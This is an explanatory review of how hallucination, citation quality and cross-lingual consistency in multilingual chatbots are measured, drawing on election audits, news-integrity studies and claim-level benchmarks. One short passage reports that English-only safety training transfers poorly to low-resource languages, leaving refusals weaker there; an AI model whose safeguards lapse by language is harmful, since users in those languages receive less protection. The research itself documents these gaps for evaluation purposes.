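# Hallucination in multilingual chatbots: how accuracy, citations and cross-lingual alignment are measured, and where they fail

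## What the terms mean and what is in dispute

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in dozens of languages. Each runs on a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Some of the answers are false, and a chatbot can answer the same question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another.

In June 2026, for example, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, asked six chatbots whether people can vote by mail in each of ten US states. They asked each question once in English and once in Spanish, and the correct answer was the same in both languages. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 77 percent of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42 percent of the Spanish ones.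 In Spanish, Meta's Muse Spark gave a full answer for only one of the ten states, Arizona.

Not all of those failures were hallucinations. Across all the ordinary voting questions, about 64 percent of the drop from English to Spanish came from answers that were right on the main point but were vague or left something out, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. An omission like that can cause someone to lose their vote, but it is different from a false statement, and a score that combines the two will overstate how much a chatbot makes up.

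### Factuality and faithfulness

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the source given to the model does not support. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) gives an example of each. A model makes a factuality error when it puts the Eiffel Tower in London, because that is false whatever the source text says. It makes a faithfulness error when it summarises a passage about climate change and adds a claim the passage does not contain, even if the claim is true.

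An answer can also be faithful to its source but factually wrong, which matters a good deal for chatbots that search the web. Arizona used to give voters five business days after a federal election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. A temporary law changed that to five calendar days for elections through 2026. Five of the six chatbots gave the old deadline, and de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find. If a chatbot copied the old rule from an outdated web page, its answer would pass a faithfulness test despite being wrong about the law.

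The two errors also call for different tests. To check factuality, researchers need a trusted outside answer, which someone has to compile. To check faithfulness, they need only the source text and the model's answer, so it is easier to cover many languages. Thoresen and Smart took Wikipedia passages with questions attached, had a language model write subtly wrong answers, and used the results to train detectors that flag unsupported words in 30 European languages.

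### Answering from memory and answering from a search

A model answering a closed-book question can use only what it learned in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for documents and gives their text to the model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. On the live web, the system must find the right page, judge whether to trust it, reconcile it with pages that disagree, and reproduce the exact figure or name in the answer. Any of these steps can fail, and a step that works well on English pages may work badly on Hindi ones.

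How much search adds depends on the question. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 questions from same-day BBC News stories in six languages and put them to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. The events happened after the models' training data ended. In a follow-up comparison, the participating chatbots answered 89 to 97 percent of the five-option questions correctly with search on, and 51 to 61 percent with search off. Blind guessing would give 20 percent, so a model can evidently infer a fair amount about the news from what it learned in training.

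Commercial chatbots answer sometimes from a web search and sometimes from memory, often without the user noticing. In the election test, web search was always available, yet some answers had no citations, which de la Fuente and colleagues read as a likely sign that the model had skipped the search. Only a third of those answers were complete, and among the Spanish ones, fewer than one in ten were. The accuracy of "a chatbot with search" in a given language therefore reflects a mix of search and memory, and the mix may differ between languages.

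### One model, many languages, unequal text

Developers train one set of parameters on a huge collection of text in many languages, in whatever proportions the collection contains them, rather than building a separate component for Hindi or Icelandic. A high-resource language, such as English or German, has a lot of text available for training and search, while a low-resource language has little. The terms refer to the supply of text rather than the number of speakers, so Hausa is low-resource for most purposes even though it has tens of millions of speakers.

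Much of the resulting ability is a by-product, and the models' descriptions of it are inaccurate. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), a study of what it calls "incidental multilingualism", compared the languages that models listed as supported with the languages they could handle. GPT-5.4 did not list Balinese, but when asked in Balinese to translate a sentence into English, with an explicit option to decline, it produced a serviceable translation. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with Akan, a language of Ghana.

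Scarcity of text in a language affects a model's answers even when the model is given a passage containing the answer. Thoresen and Smart gave five openly available models a Wikipedia passage and a question about it, then ran their detector over the answers. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the detector flagged at least one unsupported token (a word or word fragment) in 3 percent of English answers and 19 percent of Icelandic ones. For the smallest, the figures were 7 and 60 percent. These models are far weaker than the best current chatbots, and Thoresen and Smart give two reasons why the Icelandic figures may be too high. The detector probably gives more false alarms in languages where its training data was noisier. Tokens also tend to be shorter in low-resource languages, so an Icelandic answer contains more of them that could be flagged.

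Targeted training can offset some of the imbalance. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a test of everyday knowledge, small models built specifically for French, German or Italian often did at least as well in that language as in English. But all three languages have plenty of text, so the result may not hold for languages with much less, such as Yorùbá.

### Three meanings of "cross-lingual alignment"

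The phrase "cross-lingual alignment" turns up constantly in this literature, with at least three meanings.

For researchers who study the inside of models, cross-lingual alignment means representational alignment. A model turns each sentence into long lists of numbers, called internal representations. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) describes alignment as mapping inputs with the same meaning in different languages to similar representations. Researchers measure it by feeding in a sentence and its translation and computing how close the two representations are. They are interested in this because of an account of how models answer questions in different languages, which *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out in steps. In this account, the model converts a question from its original language into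 a shared conceptual form, which in many models leans towards English. It looks up the fact in that form, then converts the result back into the language of the question. A fact the model holds can get lost at either conversion.

Others use "cross-lingual alignment" to mean that the model gives the same answer to the same question in two languages, whether or not the answer is right. A clearer name for this is cross-lingual consistency. Anyone with access to the chatbot can test it, whereas examining representations requires access to the model's internals. The two properties are connected, but one does not guarantee the other. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, concluded that similar representations might be necessary for consistent answers but are not sufficient. Liu and colleagues also apply "alignment"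 to outputs, using "entity-level alignment" for a test of whether the model can correctly translate the names in a question.

In AI safety, alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend, which includes being honest, correcting false premises and refusing dangerous requests. Cross-lingual alignment in this sense means that the model is equally honest and careful in every language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training in English alone does not ensure safe behaviour in other languages, even for the same categories of harm, and that safe behaviour carries over better between related languages such as Polish and Czech. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked for an explanation in models' internal representations. It found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages connect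 only weakly to the internal patterns that English safety training produces, but acknowledges that this evidence is correlational.

Conduct can also differ between languages in less obvious ways than a failed refusal. When de la Fuente and colleagues put leading questions built on false election claims to their six chatbots, the chatbots refuted the claims at almost the same rate in English (91 percent) and Spanish (89 percent). But about 3 percent of the English answers came without any source, compared with one in six of the Spanish answers, so Spanish readers more often had no source to check. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in tests for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 32 percent of Spanish voting questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the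 same questions in English. That is unequal service, but a blank reply misleads nobody and should not count as a hallucination. Conduct also includes calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy and consistency are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. Suppose a model answers ten questions in English and the same ten in Hindi.

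| Questions | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right |
| 7 and 8 | right | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | right |

The model scores 8 out of 10 in each language, so the language gap, the difference between the two scores, is zero. But it answers only six questions correctly in both languages. It answers questions 7 and 8 correctly only in English, and questions 9 and 10 only in Hindi. A user who asks in only one language therefore gets eight correct answers, even though the model can answer all ten correctly in at least one language.

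Researchers have several ways to put a number on this:

- Plain agreement counts how often the two answers match. Here that is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent, since a right answer and a wrong one cannot match.
- Directional consistency, the measure in *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), starts from what the model gets right in English and asks what share is still right in the other language. That gives 6 out of 8, or 75 percent.
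- The Jaccard index, which Liu and colleagues use, divides the questions right in both languages by those right in at least one. That gives 6 out of 10, or 60 percent.

Now move the Hindi errors to questions 9 and 10, where the English errors already are. Accuracy stays at 8 out of 10 in both languages. Directional consistency and the Jaccard index both jump to 100 percent. Plain agreement lands somewhere between 80 and 100 percent, depending on whether the model makes the same mistake in both languages or two different ones. A shared mistake counts as a success for plain agreement and drops out of the Jaccard index altogether. So two papers that both report "consistency" may not be reporting the same thing. (The transfer score, a further relative, tracks whether a fact learned in one language is available in another.)

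The Jaccard index also tends to rise with accuracy. If a model answers 8 out of 10 questions correctly in each of two languages and its errors are independent, it is expected to get 6.4 of the 10 right in both, which gives an index of about 67 percent. At 5 out of 10, the index is about 33 percent. A model can therefore look more consistent just because it gets more answers right, so it is more informative to compare its overlap with the overlap expected from its accuracy alone. Higher accuracy also does not guarantee consistency. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, larger models were more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably from language to language.

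A high consistency score also does not prove knowledge. *SWORD* (2026) distorted true statements into false ones and asked models to judge them in several languages. On the distorted statements, the Qwen3 models lost the grouping by language family that other models showed. The paper attributes this apparent evenness across languages to a habit of answering "false". Disagreement between languages does not mean that one of the answers is right. Factchequeado (2024), a fact-checking outlet for Spanish speakers in the United States, reported on a test in which 48 percent of 250 chatbot answers to voters' questions in English and Spanish contained incorrect information. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, which covers the same investigation, adds that the same question often drew very different answers in the two languages, and that often both were wrong.

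### The disputes

Researchers disagree about whether the language gap is real, or at least whether it persists in the best models. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 stayed within about six points of their English scores when questions about Britain and the United States came in four Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost roughly two thirds of what they had got right in English. Clumsy translations, or an automatic judge that marks one language more harshly, may account for some of any gap. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* checked its judge by translating answers in both directions, and those first written in English still scored higher. The cause of the gap is also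 disputed. On questions about Nigeria, the models in *NaijaFacts* did no better when they answered in English, which suggests that they lacked the facts in any language. Suzgun and colleagues, who tested fresh news, trace over 70 percent of errors to the search step and blame it for the low score in Hindi, 79 percent against 89 to 91 elsewhere. Each explanation could be right for the kind of question its study tested. Finally, there is disagreement about the goal. Ai and colleagues hold that knowledge should be the same in every language, because speakers of different languages refer to the same things. But Proof News describes chatbots that answered Spanish questions about voting with information on elections in Latin America and Spain, which was useless to a voter in Arizona, though it might have suited someone in Madrid.

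## What audits of public chatbots find in different languages

In an audit, people outside the AI companies ask public chatbots questions and grade the answers. Journalists and election monitors have run most of the multilingual audits, and their results have led to two opposing views. The evidence that chatbots fail about equally in every language comes mainly from a large study of news questions, most of them asked in Europe. The best evidence that chatbots fail more outside English is a study of US voting questions asked in English and Spanish.

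### News questions in fourteen languages

The plainest claim that chatbots fail equally across languages is on the web page for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. According to the page, AI routinely misrepresents news "no matter which language, territory, or AI platform is tested". In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, working in 14 languages, including Georgian and Norwegian. The questions came from audiences' actual searches, such as who the Pope is and how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs.

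Journalists at the broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They checked five things: whether the facts and quotations were right, whether the cited sources supported the claims, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it attributed to the broadcaster opinions that the broadcaster had not expressed, and whether it gave enough context. They rated each answer on each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

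By that standard, the EBU and the BBC found a significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. The 45 percent figure is much higher than the rate of false statements, partly because an answer with no link to a specific page counted as having a significant sourcing issue even if everything in it was true.

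Gemini had a significant issue in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three chatbots. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 percent. Gemini's higher rate came almost entirely from sourcing problems, as all four chatbots had significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 percent of their answers.

Some errors recurred across languages, which is the best evidence that the problem is general. ChatGPT in Swedish, and Copilot and Gemini in Dutch, named Pope Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April 2025 and Leo XIV had succeeded him by the time of the test. When asked in Finnish and in Portuguese why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that they had been, although two had recently spent nine months on a mission planned for eight days.

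None of this shows that the error rate is the same everywhere. In their chapter on countries and languages, the researchers warn that they did not design the study for such comparisons. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers in its language. The share with a significant issue ranged from 26 to 67 percent across these sets, and for accuracy alone from 8 to 40 percent. If every set had a true rate of 45 percent for significant issues of any kind, chance would put most samples of 120 between about 36 and 54 percent. The actual spread is more than twice as wide, so chance cannot explain all of the difference between the sets.

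Language may explain some of the difference between broadcasters' scores, but grading and prompts may also have contributed. Journalists at one broadcaster may have graded more strictly than those at another, despite shared training materials. Each prompt began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, so a Lithuanian prompt asked for material from LRT and a British one for material from BBC News. That search is harder when the broadcaster has a small online presence. The EBU report gives only the lowest and highest scores, without naming the broadcasters that recorded them. Three broadcasters graded answers in German, and their separate results would have shown how much scores vary when the language stays the same.

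Chatbots show some signs of doing better in English. They left out links less often when they answered in English. In the BBC's set, 37 percent of answers had a significant issue, and Gemini's rate of serious sourcing problems was 47 percent, compared with 72 percent overall. However, the BBC set includes some extra questions and is only one of four sets in English. Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB, reported that most answers to its Georgian prompts drew on English-language summaries instead of its own site. When Perplexity found nothing on GPB's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it answered that, according to GPB, he had not.

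The study therefore supports a weaker claim than equal failure: serious errors turned up in every language that the broadcasters tested.

### Voting questions in English and Spanish

Researchers can compare two languages fairly only if they use the same questions, graders and definition of a good answer for both. The election study by de la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) comes much closer to this. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about how to vote and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They put every question to the six chatbots in both languages, which produced 2,400 answers.

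The researchers compiled a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources. A language model compared every response with that reference and listed possible errors, and seven analysts then graded the responses by hand. The top grade went to answers that were current, clear and complete. Answers were graded incomplete if they were basically correct but could still cause a voter to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. Two further grades covered outdated and plainly inaccurate answers.

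In English, 71 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. In Spanish, 55 percent were. Outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12 to 18 percent, and incomplete or hedging answers made up the rest of the drop, about 64 percent of it. All six models did worse in Spanish, by very different amounts:

| Model | Accurate and complete in English (%) | Accurate and complete in Spanish (%) |
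|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84 | below 64 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 | 40 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 |

Each figure is based on 150 answers, and the researchers asked each question only once, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. By a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent, drops of 7 or 10 points could be due to chance in samples of this size, so the results for GPT-5.5 and Grok are each weak evidence on their own. The overall drop is based on 900 answers per language and is far too large to be due to chance.

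The gap also varied by state. It was widest in Minnesota, where the score fell from 77 percent in English to 50 percent in Spanish. Pennsylvania had the highest English score, 82 percent, but scored only 57 percent in Spanish. States with more Spanish speakers did not clearly get more complete answers in Spanish.

The report gives its main figure, the gap, as 16 percentage points in most places, which matches the published percentages (71 minus 55), but as 14 in a sentence about the leading questions. The same sentence gives the difference in refuting false claims as one percentage point, although the rates printed elsewhere differ by two. Both smaller figures may be left over from an earlier count.

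The language gap nearly vanished on those leading questions, and Muse Spark refuted more of the false claims in Spanish (82 percent) than in English (76 percent). The gap may be small partly because the measure is coarser. A chatbot needs only one correct verdict to refute a claim, whereas a complete answer about mail voting needs the deadline, the identification rules and the exceptions. De la Fuente and colleagues also point out that news media had already debunked many of the claims at length. When they asked about ballot harvesting in North Carolina, a less clear-cut subject, only Grok refuted the claim.

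The quality of the refutations differed between English and Spanish. Chatbots directed the user to an official source in 81 percent of English answers and 69 percent of Spanish ones. Every model except Muse Spark gave fewer citations in Spanish. Only about 2 percent of responses introduced new false claims, but this happened twice as often in Spanish as in English. A language model graded this part of the study, and analysts checked only 5 percent of its work.

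The scores have several limitations. The researchers tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards built into the consumer apps. They typed the questions for Meta's chatbot by hand, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. They picked states where voting rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes errors more likely than in the country as a whole. Most of these limitations apply to both English and Spanish, so they cast more doubt on the accuracy scores themselves than on the gap between the two languages.

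The analysts took the 25 questions on which the English and Spanish grades differed most and reread all 300 responses side by side. This check could find false differences between the languages but not false matches, so any remaining errors probably make the 16-point gap look too small. A difference in the wording of one question could have the opposite effect. The English question about mail voting in Michigan also asks whether a voter must request a ballot before every election, but the Spanish version doesn't, so a Spanish answer could lose marks for omitting something the question didn't ask. One such mismatch among 150 questions cannot produce a 16-point gap, and DeepSeek gave a complete answer to that question in Spanish.

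### Whether omission rules out missing knowledge

De la Fuente and colleagues argue from the large share of incomplete answers that the Spanish gap comes mostly from omission rather than a lack of underlying knowledge. They therefore think it is unlikely to close on its own as models improve, and they want developers to treat it as a separate problem.

A grade of "incomplete" doesn't show why an answer left something out. The analysts would give the same grade whether a model omitted provisional ballots because it had no information about them or because it had the information but wrote a less detailed answer in Spanish.

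Some of the study's evidence favours the researchers' reading. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, and the chatbots cited much the same mix of sources in both languages. An example from Utah also shows that a chatbot can omit a fact it is able to supply. Utah asks mail voters to write four digits from an identity document on the ballot, but if they forget, officials can check the signature instead. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 responses mentioned the digits, and 4 of those 9 mentioned the signature check. But these counts combine English and Spanish, so they don't show that omission is worse in Spanish.

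Other evidence suggests that the information was missing rather than left out. More than a third of the drop came from outdated or wrong answers, which are hard to describe as omissions. The Spanish answers without citations, probably written without a web search, were also almost never complete. The 64 percent is a net figure, so some answers may have gone from complete to incomplete while others went from incomplete to wrong, and the number of each can't be worked out from the totals.

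Researchers could settle much of this by asking a follow-up question. If a Spanish answer leaves out the deadline, they can ask for it in Spanish. A correct reply would mean that the chatbot could have included the deadline in its first answer.

The table gives mixed support to the prediction that better models will not close the gap. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in English and lost the least in Spanish, which is evidence against the prediction. But Gemini, which was second in English, lost more than 20 points, about as much as the two weakest models.

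### The election tests of 2024

Proof News and Factchequeado tested five models in English and Spanish before the 2024 US presidential election. More than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43 percent of the English ones (Fortune, 2024). Meta's Llama 3 got nearly two thirds of its Spanish answers wrong and about half of its English ones. Some answers also differed in emphasis. Proof News found that when asked about voter fraud in English, Gemini began by calling it "incredibly rare", but in Spanish it began with a list of methods for rooting out fraud.

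In 2026, ISD found that 12 percent of answers in English and 18 percent in Spanish were outdated or inaccurate. Compared with the earlier numbers, these figures suggest that chatbots have become much more accurate about US elections in both languages, though they are still less accurate in Spanish. The two teams used different questions and grading rules, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

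The results in Europe were harder to interpret. Democracy Reporting International's *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024) tested four chatbots in ten languages with ten questions about the European Parliament elections. The answers were worst in Portuguese and Turkish, but many of the questions named a country that changed with the language. For example, three of the chatbots explained how to vote by mail in Portugal, where that was not possible. They might have made the same mistake if asked about Portugal in English, so the cause may have been poor information about the country rather than the language of the question.

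The Turkish errors look more like a true effect of language. Although the questions were explicitly about the European Parliament, the chatbots mixed in information about elections in Turkey. This resembles the Spanish answers from the same year that described voting in Latin America. In both cases, the language of the question seems to have led the chatbot to give information about the wrong country.

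Other European tests of the period recorded errors without measuring a gap between languages. Correctiv (2024), a German newsroom, asked three chatbots twelve questions in German, English and Russian. Copilot mixed up the leading candidates, and ChatGPT recommended Telegram channels that did not exist. An earlier investigation by AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch found systemic errors and evasion in Copilot's answers about Swiss and German state elections, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections*.

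### False stories in the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, checks whether chatbots repeat false claims that are circulating online. Its report *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025) covers ten chatbots in seven languages. The failure rate was 55 percent in Russian, 51 in Chinese, 48 in Spanish, 43 in both German and English, 39 in Italian and 34 in French.

In only three of the six other languages NewsGuard tested did chatbots spread misinformation more readily than in English. They did as well in German as in English, and better in Italian and French. NewsGuard nevertheless announced that chatbots spread misinformation more readily outside English. Its explanation, which also doesn't treat English as a special case, is that chatbots favour the most widely available content in a language, so they do worst where state media dominate and independent outlets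 are few.

The ranking of languages may also depend on which false claims the analysts chose. According to NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the failure rate of the ten chatbots rose from 44 to 62 percent between one audit and the next, a larger difference than the 12 points that separated English from Russian a month later. Both the news stories and the chatbots change between audits. If a new set of stories can change the overall score that much, it could also change the order of the languages.

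A later test, reported by Lin and Blachez (2026) in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, was better suited to comparing languages because it used the same ten pro-China falsehoods in English and Mandarin. For each falsehood, they asked 11 chatbots one neutral question and one that assumed it was true. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 24 percent of English answers and 33 percent of Mandarin answers. Eight did worse in Mandarin, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

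The sources cited may partly explain the difference between the English and Mandarin answers. One false claim in the test was that eight million people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach their president. When asked about it in English, Mistral's chatbot replied that there was no credible evidence of such a petition. When asked in Mandarin, it confirmed the claim and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Across the test, Mandarin answers cited the Chinese pages of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, while English answers never cited Sputnik.

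The subject of the claims made a larger difference than the language. Chatbots repeated 35 percent of the claims about Taiwan and 20 percent of those about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover Taiwanese local news, so Chinese state media fill the search results in either language. The figures for individual chatbots are uncertain because each chatbot gave only 20 answers per language, on ten claims. Meta's rise from 10 to 25 percent between languages, the widest gap in the test, is a difference of three wrong answers.

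An ISD investigation found that language had almost no effect on how often chatbots cited sources tied to the Russian state. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Of the 300 answers, 18 percent cited sources tied to the Russian state. Such sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 each in French and German, a difference that chance could easily produce. The wording of the question mattered far more. Chatbots cited these sources in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions and 24 percent of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

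This result is more consistent with NewsGuard's than it first appears. The investigation did not include Russian or Chinese, the two languages in which NewsGuard found the most failures. In addition, most of the Russian sources cited in the Spanish and Italian answers were in English. ChatGPT cited the same English article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, in answer to Italian, Spanish and German prompts. If a chatbot finds the same English pages whichever European language the user writes in, its answers will have the same weaknesses.

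The most encouraging recent result comes from an English-only test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of them and failed less often than ordinary search results did. In ISD's election study, chatbots refuted around 90 percent of claims, but many of those claims dated from 2020 and fact-checkers had covered them for years, while the stories NPR used were less than eight months old. Neither result shows how chatbots handle a new falsehood in a language with few fact-checkers.

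### How the audits can disagree without any being wrong

Much of the disagreement between audits comes from what each team counts as a failure. In ISD's data, collected from the same chatbots in the same month, the gap between English and Spanish is 16, 6 or 1 percentage points, depending on the definition. The failure rates are 29 percent in English and 45 percent in Spanish if anything less than a complete answer counts, 12 and 18 percent if only outdated or inaccurate answers count, and 1 and 2 percent if only endorsing a false claim in a leading question counts.

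| Audit | What the questions had in common across languages | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| EBU | the same 30 news questions, each naming a different broadcaster | a serious flaw on any of five points, including missing links |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | the same questions about ten US states | anything less than accurate and complete |
| Democracy Reporting International | the same ten questions, with the country changing in some | wrong or partly wrong answers, while vague ones passed |
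| NewsGuard, early 2025 | false claims in the news | repeating the claim or giving no answer |
| Lin and Blachez | the same ten pro-China claims | repeating the claim |

Audits differ most clearly in how they score refusals. In 2024 Gemini answered most of the election questions in nine languages but consistently refused in Spanish. Democracy Reporting International considered refusals harmless because they only send voters elsewhere for information. Under NewsGuard's 2025 rules, each refusal would have counted as a failure, and Spanish would have looked like Gemini's worst language. Democracy Reporting International also accepted vague answers if they contained nothing false, while ISD marked them down. Vague answers account for most of the gap ISD found between English and Spanish, so Democracy Reporting International might have reported only a modest difference from the same answers.

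The graders also differ. One ISD team judged both languages against the same written reference. In the EBU study, 271 journalists each judged answers for their own employer, often assessing how a chatbot had used that employer's work. This gave the study expert readers in 14 languages, but its 23 sets of scores cannot safely be ranked.

The effect of a question's language is hardest to separate from the effect of the place it is about. ISD kept the place fixed by asking only about the United States, where election offices publish mainly in English. To answer in Spanish, a chatbot therefore has to carry information from one language into another. The same chatbots might do better in Spanish than in English on a question about voting in Spain. One small result points that way. TechBriefly (2025) reports that the French newspaper Les Echos tested Mistral's chatbot on false stories about France,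 President Emmanuel Macron and Brigitte Macron, and that the chatbot repeated them in 58 percent of its English answers and 31 percent of its French ones.

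## How hallucination rates are estimated in long answers

In the EBU study, journalists graded every answer by hand. But a long answer can mix dozens of true and invented statements, and few research groups can pay people to check every one in 20 or 30 languages, so researchers leave most of the checking to software. One method splits an answer into single claims and checks each against a reference text. The other uses a detector, a model trained to mark the false words in an answer. Two large studies, one using each method, reached different conclusions about whether models hallucinate more in languages with little text online.

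### Checking an answer claim by claim

Min and colleagues introduced the claim-by-claim method for English in 2023, under the name FActScore. It has four steps:

1. The model under test writes a long answer, usually a biography of a well-known person.
2. A second language model breaks the answer into short claims with one piece of information each. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes two claims.
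3. For each claim, the program fetches the relevant passage from a reference text, usually Wikipedia, and the second model judges whether the passage supports the claim.
4. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

If Wikipedia supports 30 of the 40 claims in a biography, the biography scores 75 percent. The other 10 claims may still be true, because the method doesn't separate claims that Wikipedia contradicts from those it doesn't mention. A model therefore looks less accurate when the Wikipedia article is short.

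*Multi-FAct* (2024) extended the method to nine languages and applied it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, covered 19 languages and six open models. They used three wordings of the prompt to ask each model for biographies of 485 people who have Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages. They discarded answers that were in the wrong language or repeated the same few words. Mistral 7B, a small open model from another family, split the answers into claims and checked them. Answers with fewer than ten claims lost points, since a model could otherwise score 100 percent by stating one safe fact.

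The researchers ran the test in three ways. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims.

| Languages | Prompt in English, English Wikipedia | Prompt in the target language, English Wikipedia | Prompt and Wikipedia in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| High-resource (such as Spanish) | 70.2 | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| Medium-resource (such as Hindi) | 64.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 |
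| Low-resource (such as Swahili) | 56.9 | 47.6 | 44.4 |

In every column, scores are lower for languages with less available text, but some of the drop comes from how the answers were checked. The last two columns score the same answers, but using the target language's own Wikipedia as the reference instead of English Wikipedia lowered the score by 11 points for the high-resource group and 13.5 for the medium-resource group. Other Wikipedias often have less detail for confirming a claim, and Mistral also had to work in languages it handles less well. It often translated the claims into English without being instructed to.

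The checker was imprecise even in English. The last two set-ups are nearly identical for English answers, yet Mistral found an average of 82 claims per answer in one and 103 in the other. When Chataigner and colleagues scored English Wikipedia against itself, the scores were usually between 90 and 100 percent.

The first two columns are better evidence of a real gap because the reference and the checking language stay the same. In both, the model had to answer in the target language, and only the language of the request changed. With that change, results worsened by 2 points in English, which gives a rough idea of the noise, and by 9 points in the low-resource group.

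The answers also became shorter. In the second set-up, they averaged 82 claims in English and 34 in the low-resource group. That works out to roughly 59 supported and 23 unsupported claims in an English biography, compared with 16 supported and 18 unsupported in a low-resource one. A reader of Swahili or Tamil would therefore see slightly fewer unsupported claims than a reader of English, but only about a quarter as many supported ones.

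The choice of people probably favoured English, since most of the 485 were American or spoke English. The low-resource average is also weak evidence about Malay and Javanese, because the models could rarely answer in either.

Splitting text into claims by a fixed rule would remove one source of variation. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark of 4,800 answers containing 20,700 claims, includes a program that does this, but only in English, French, Spanish and German.

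### Training a detector to mark false words

A detector takes the reference text and the answer as input and labels each token of the answer as hallucinated or not. Training it requires thousands of examples with the hallucinated tokens marked, and hardly any exist outside English.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, used machine translation to make up for the shortage of labelled training data. They started from FAVA, a set of about 30,000 English texts into which a language model had inserted errors. They translated the texts into 30 languages, carried the error labels over to the translated words, and trained Llama 3 8B on the labelled translations. There were six types of error, including wrong names, invented events and statements that can't be confirmed from the reference. Opinions also count as errors, so this definition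 of hallucination is broader than most.

The researchers then needed test answers with known errors to measure how often the detector was right. GPT-4 wrote short answers to 300 questions in each language and inserted errors of the same six types. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, the researchers also paid bilingual annotators to mark the errors without seeing GPT-4's labels. The annotators' work cost $4,581 for five languages, compared with about $2,310 for GPT-4's work in all 30.

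The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 90 to 65 in German and from 83 to 62 in Arabic when it was tested against the human labels. Even the human labels are biased towards GPT-4's, because annotators qualified only if they agreed with GPT-4 on at least 40 percent of a trial set. Where five annotators had marked the same text, the researchers also kept only the labels of the one who agreed with GPT-4 most.

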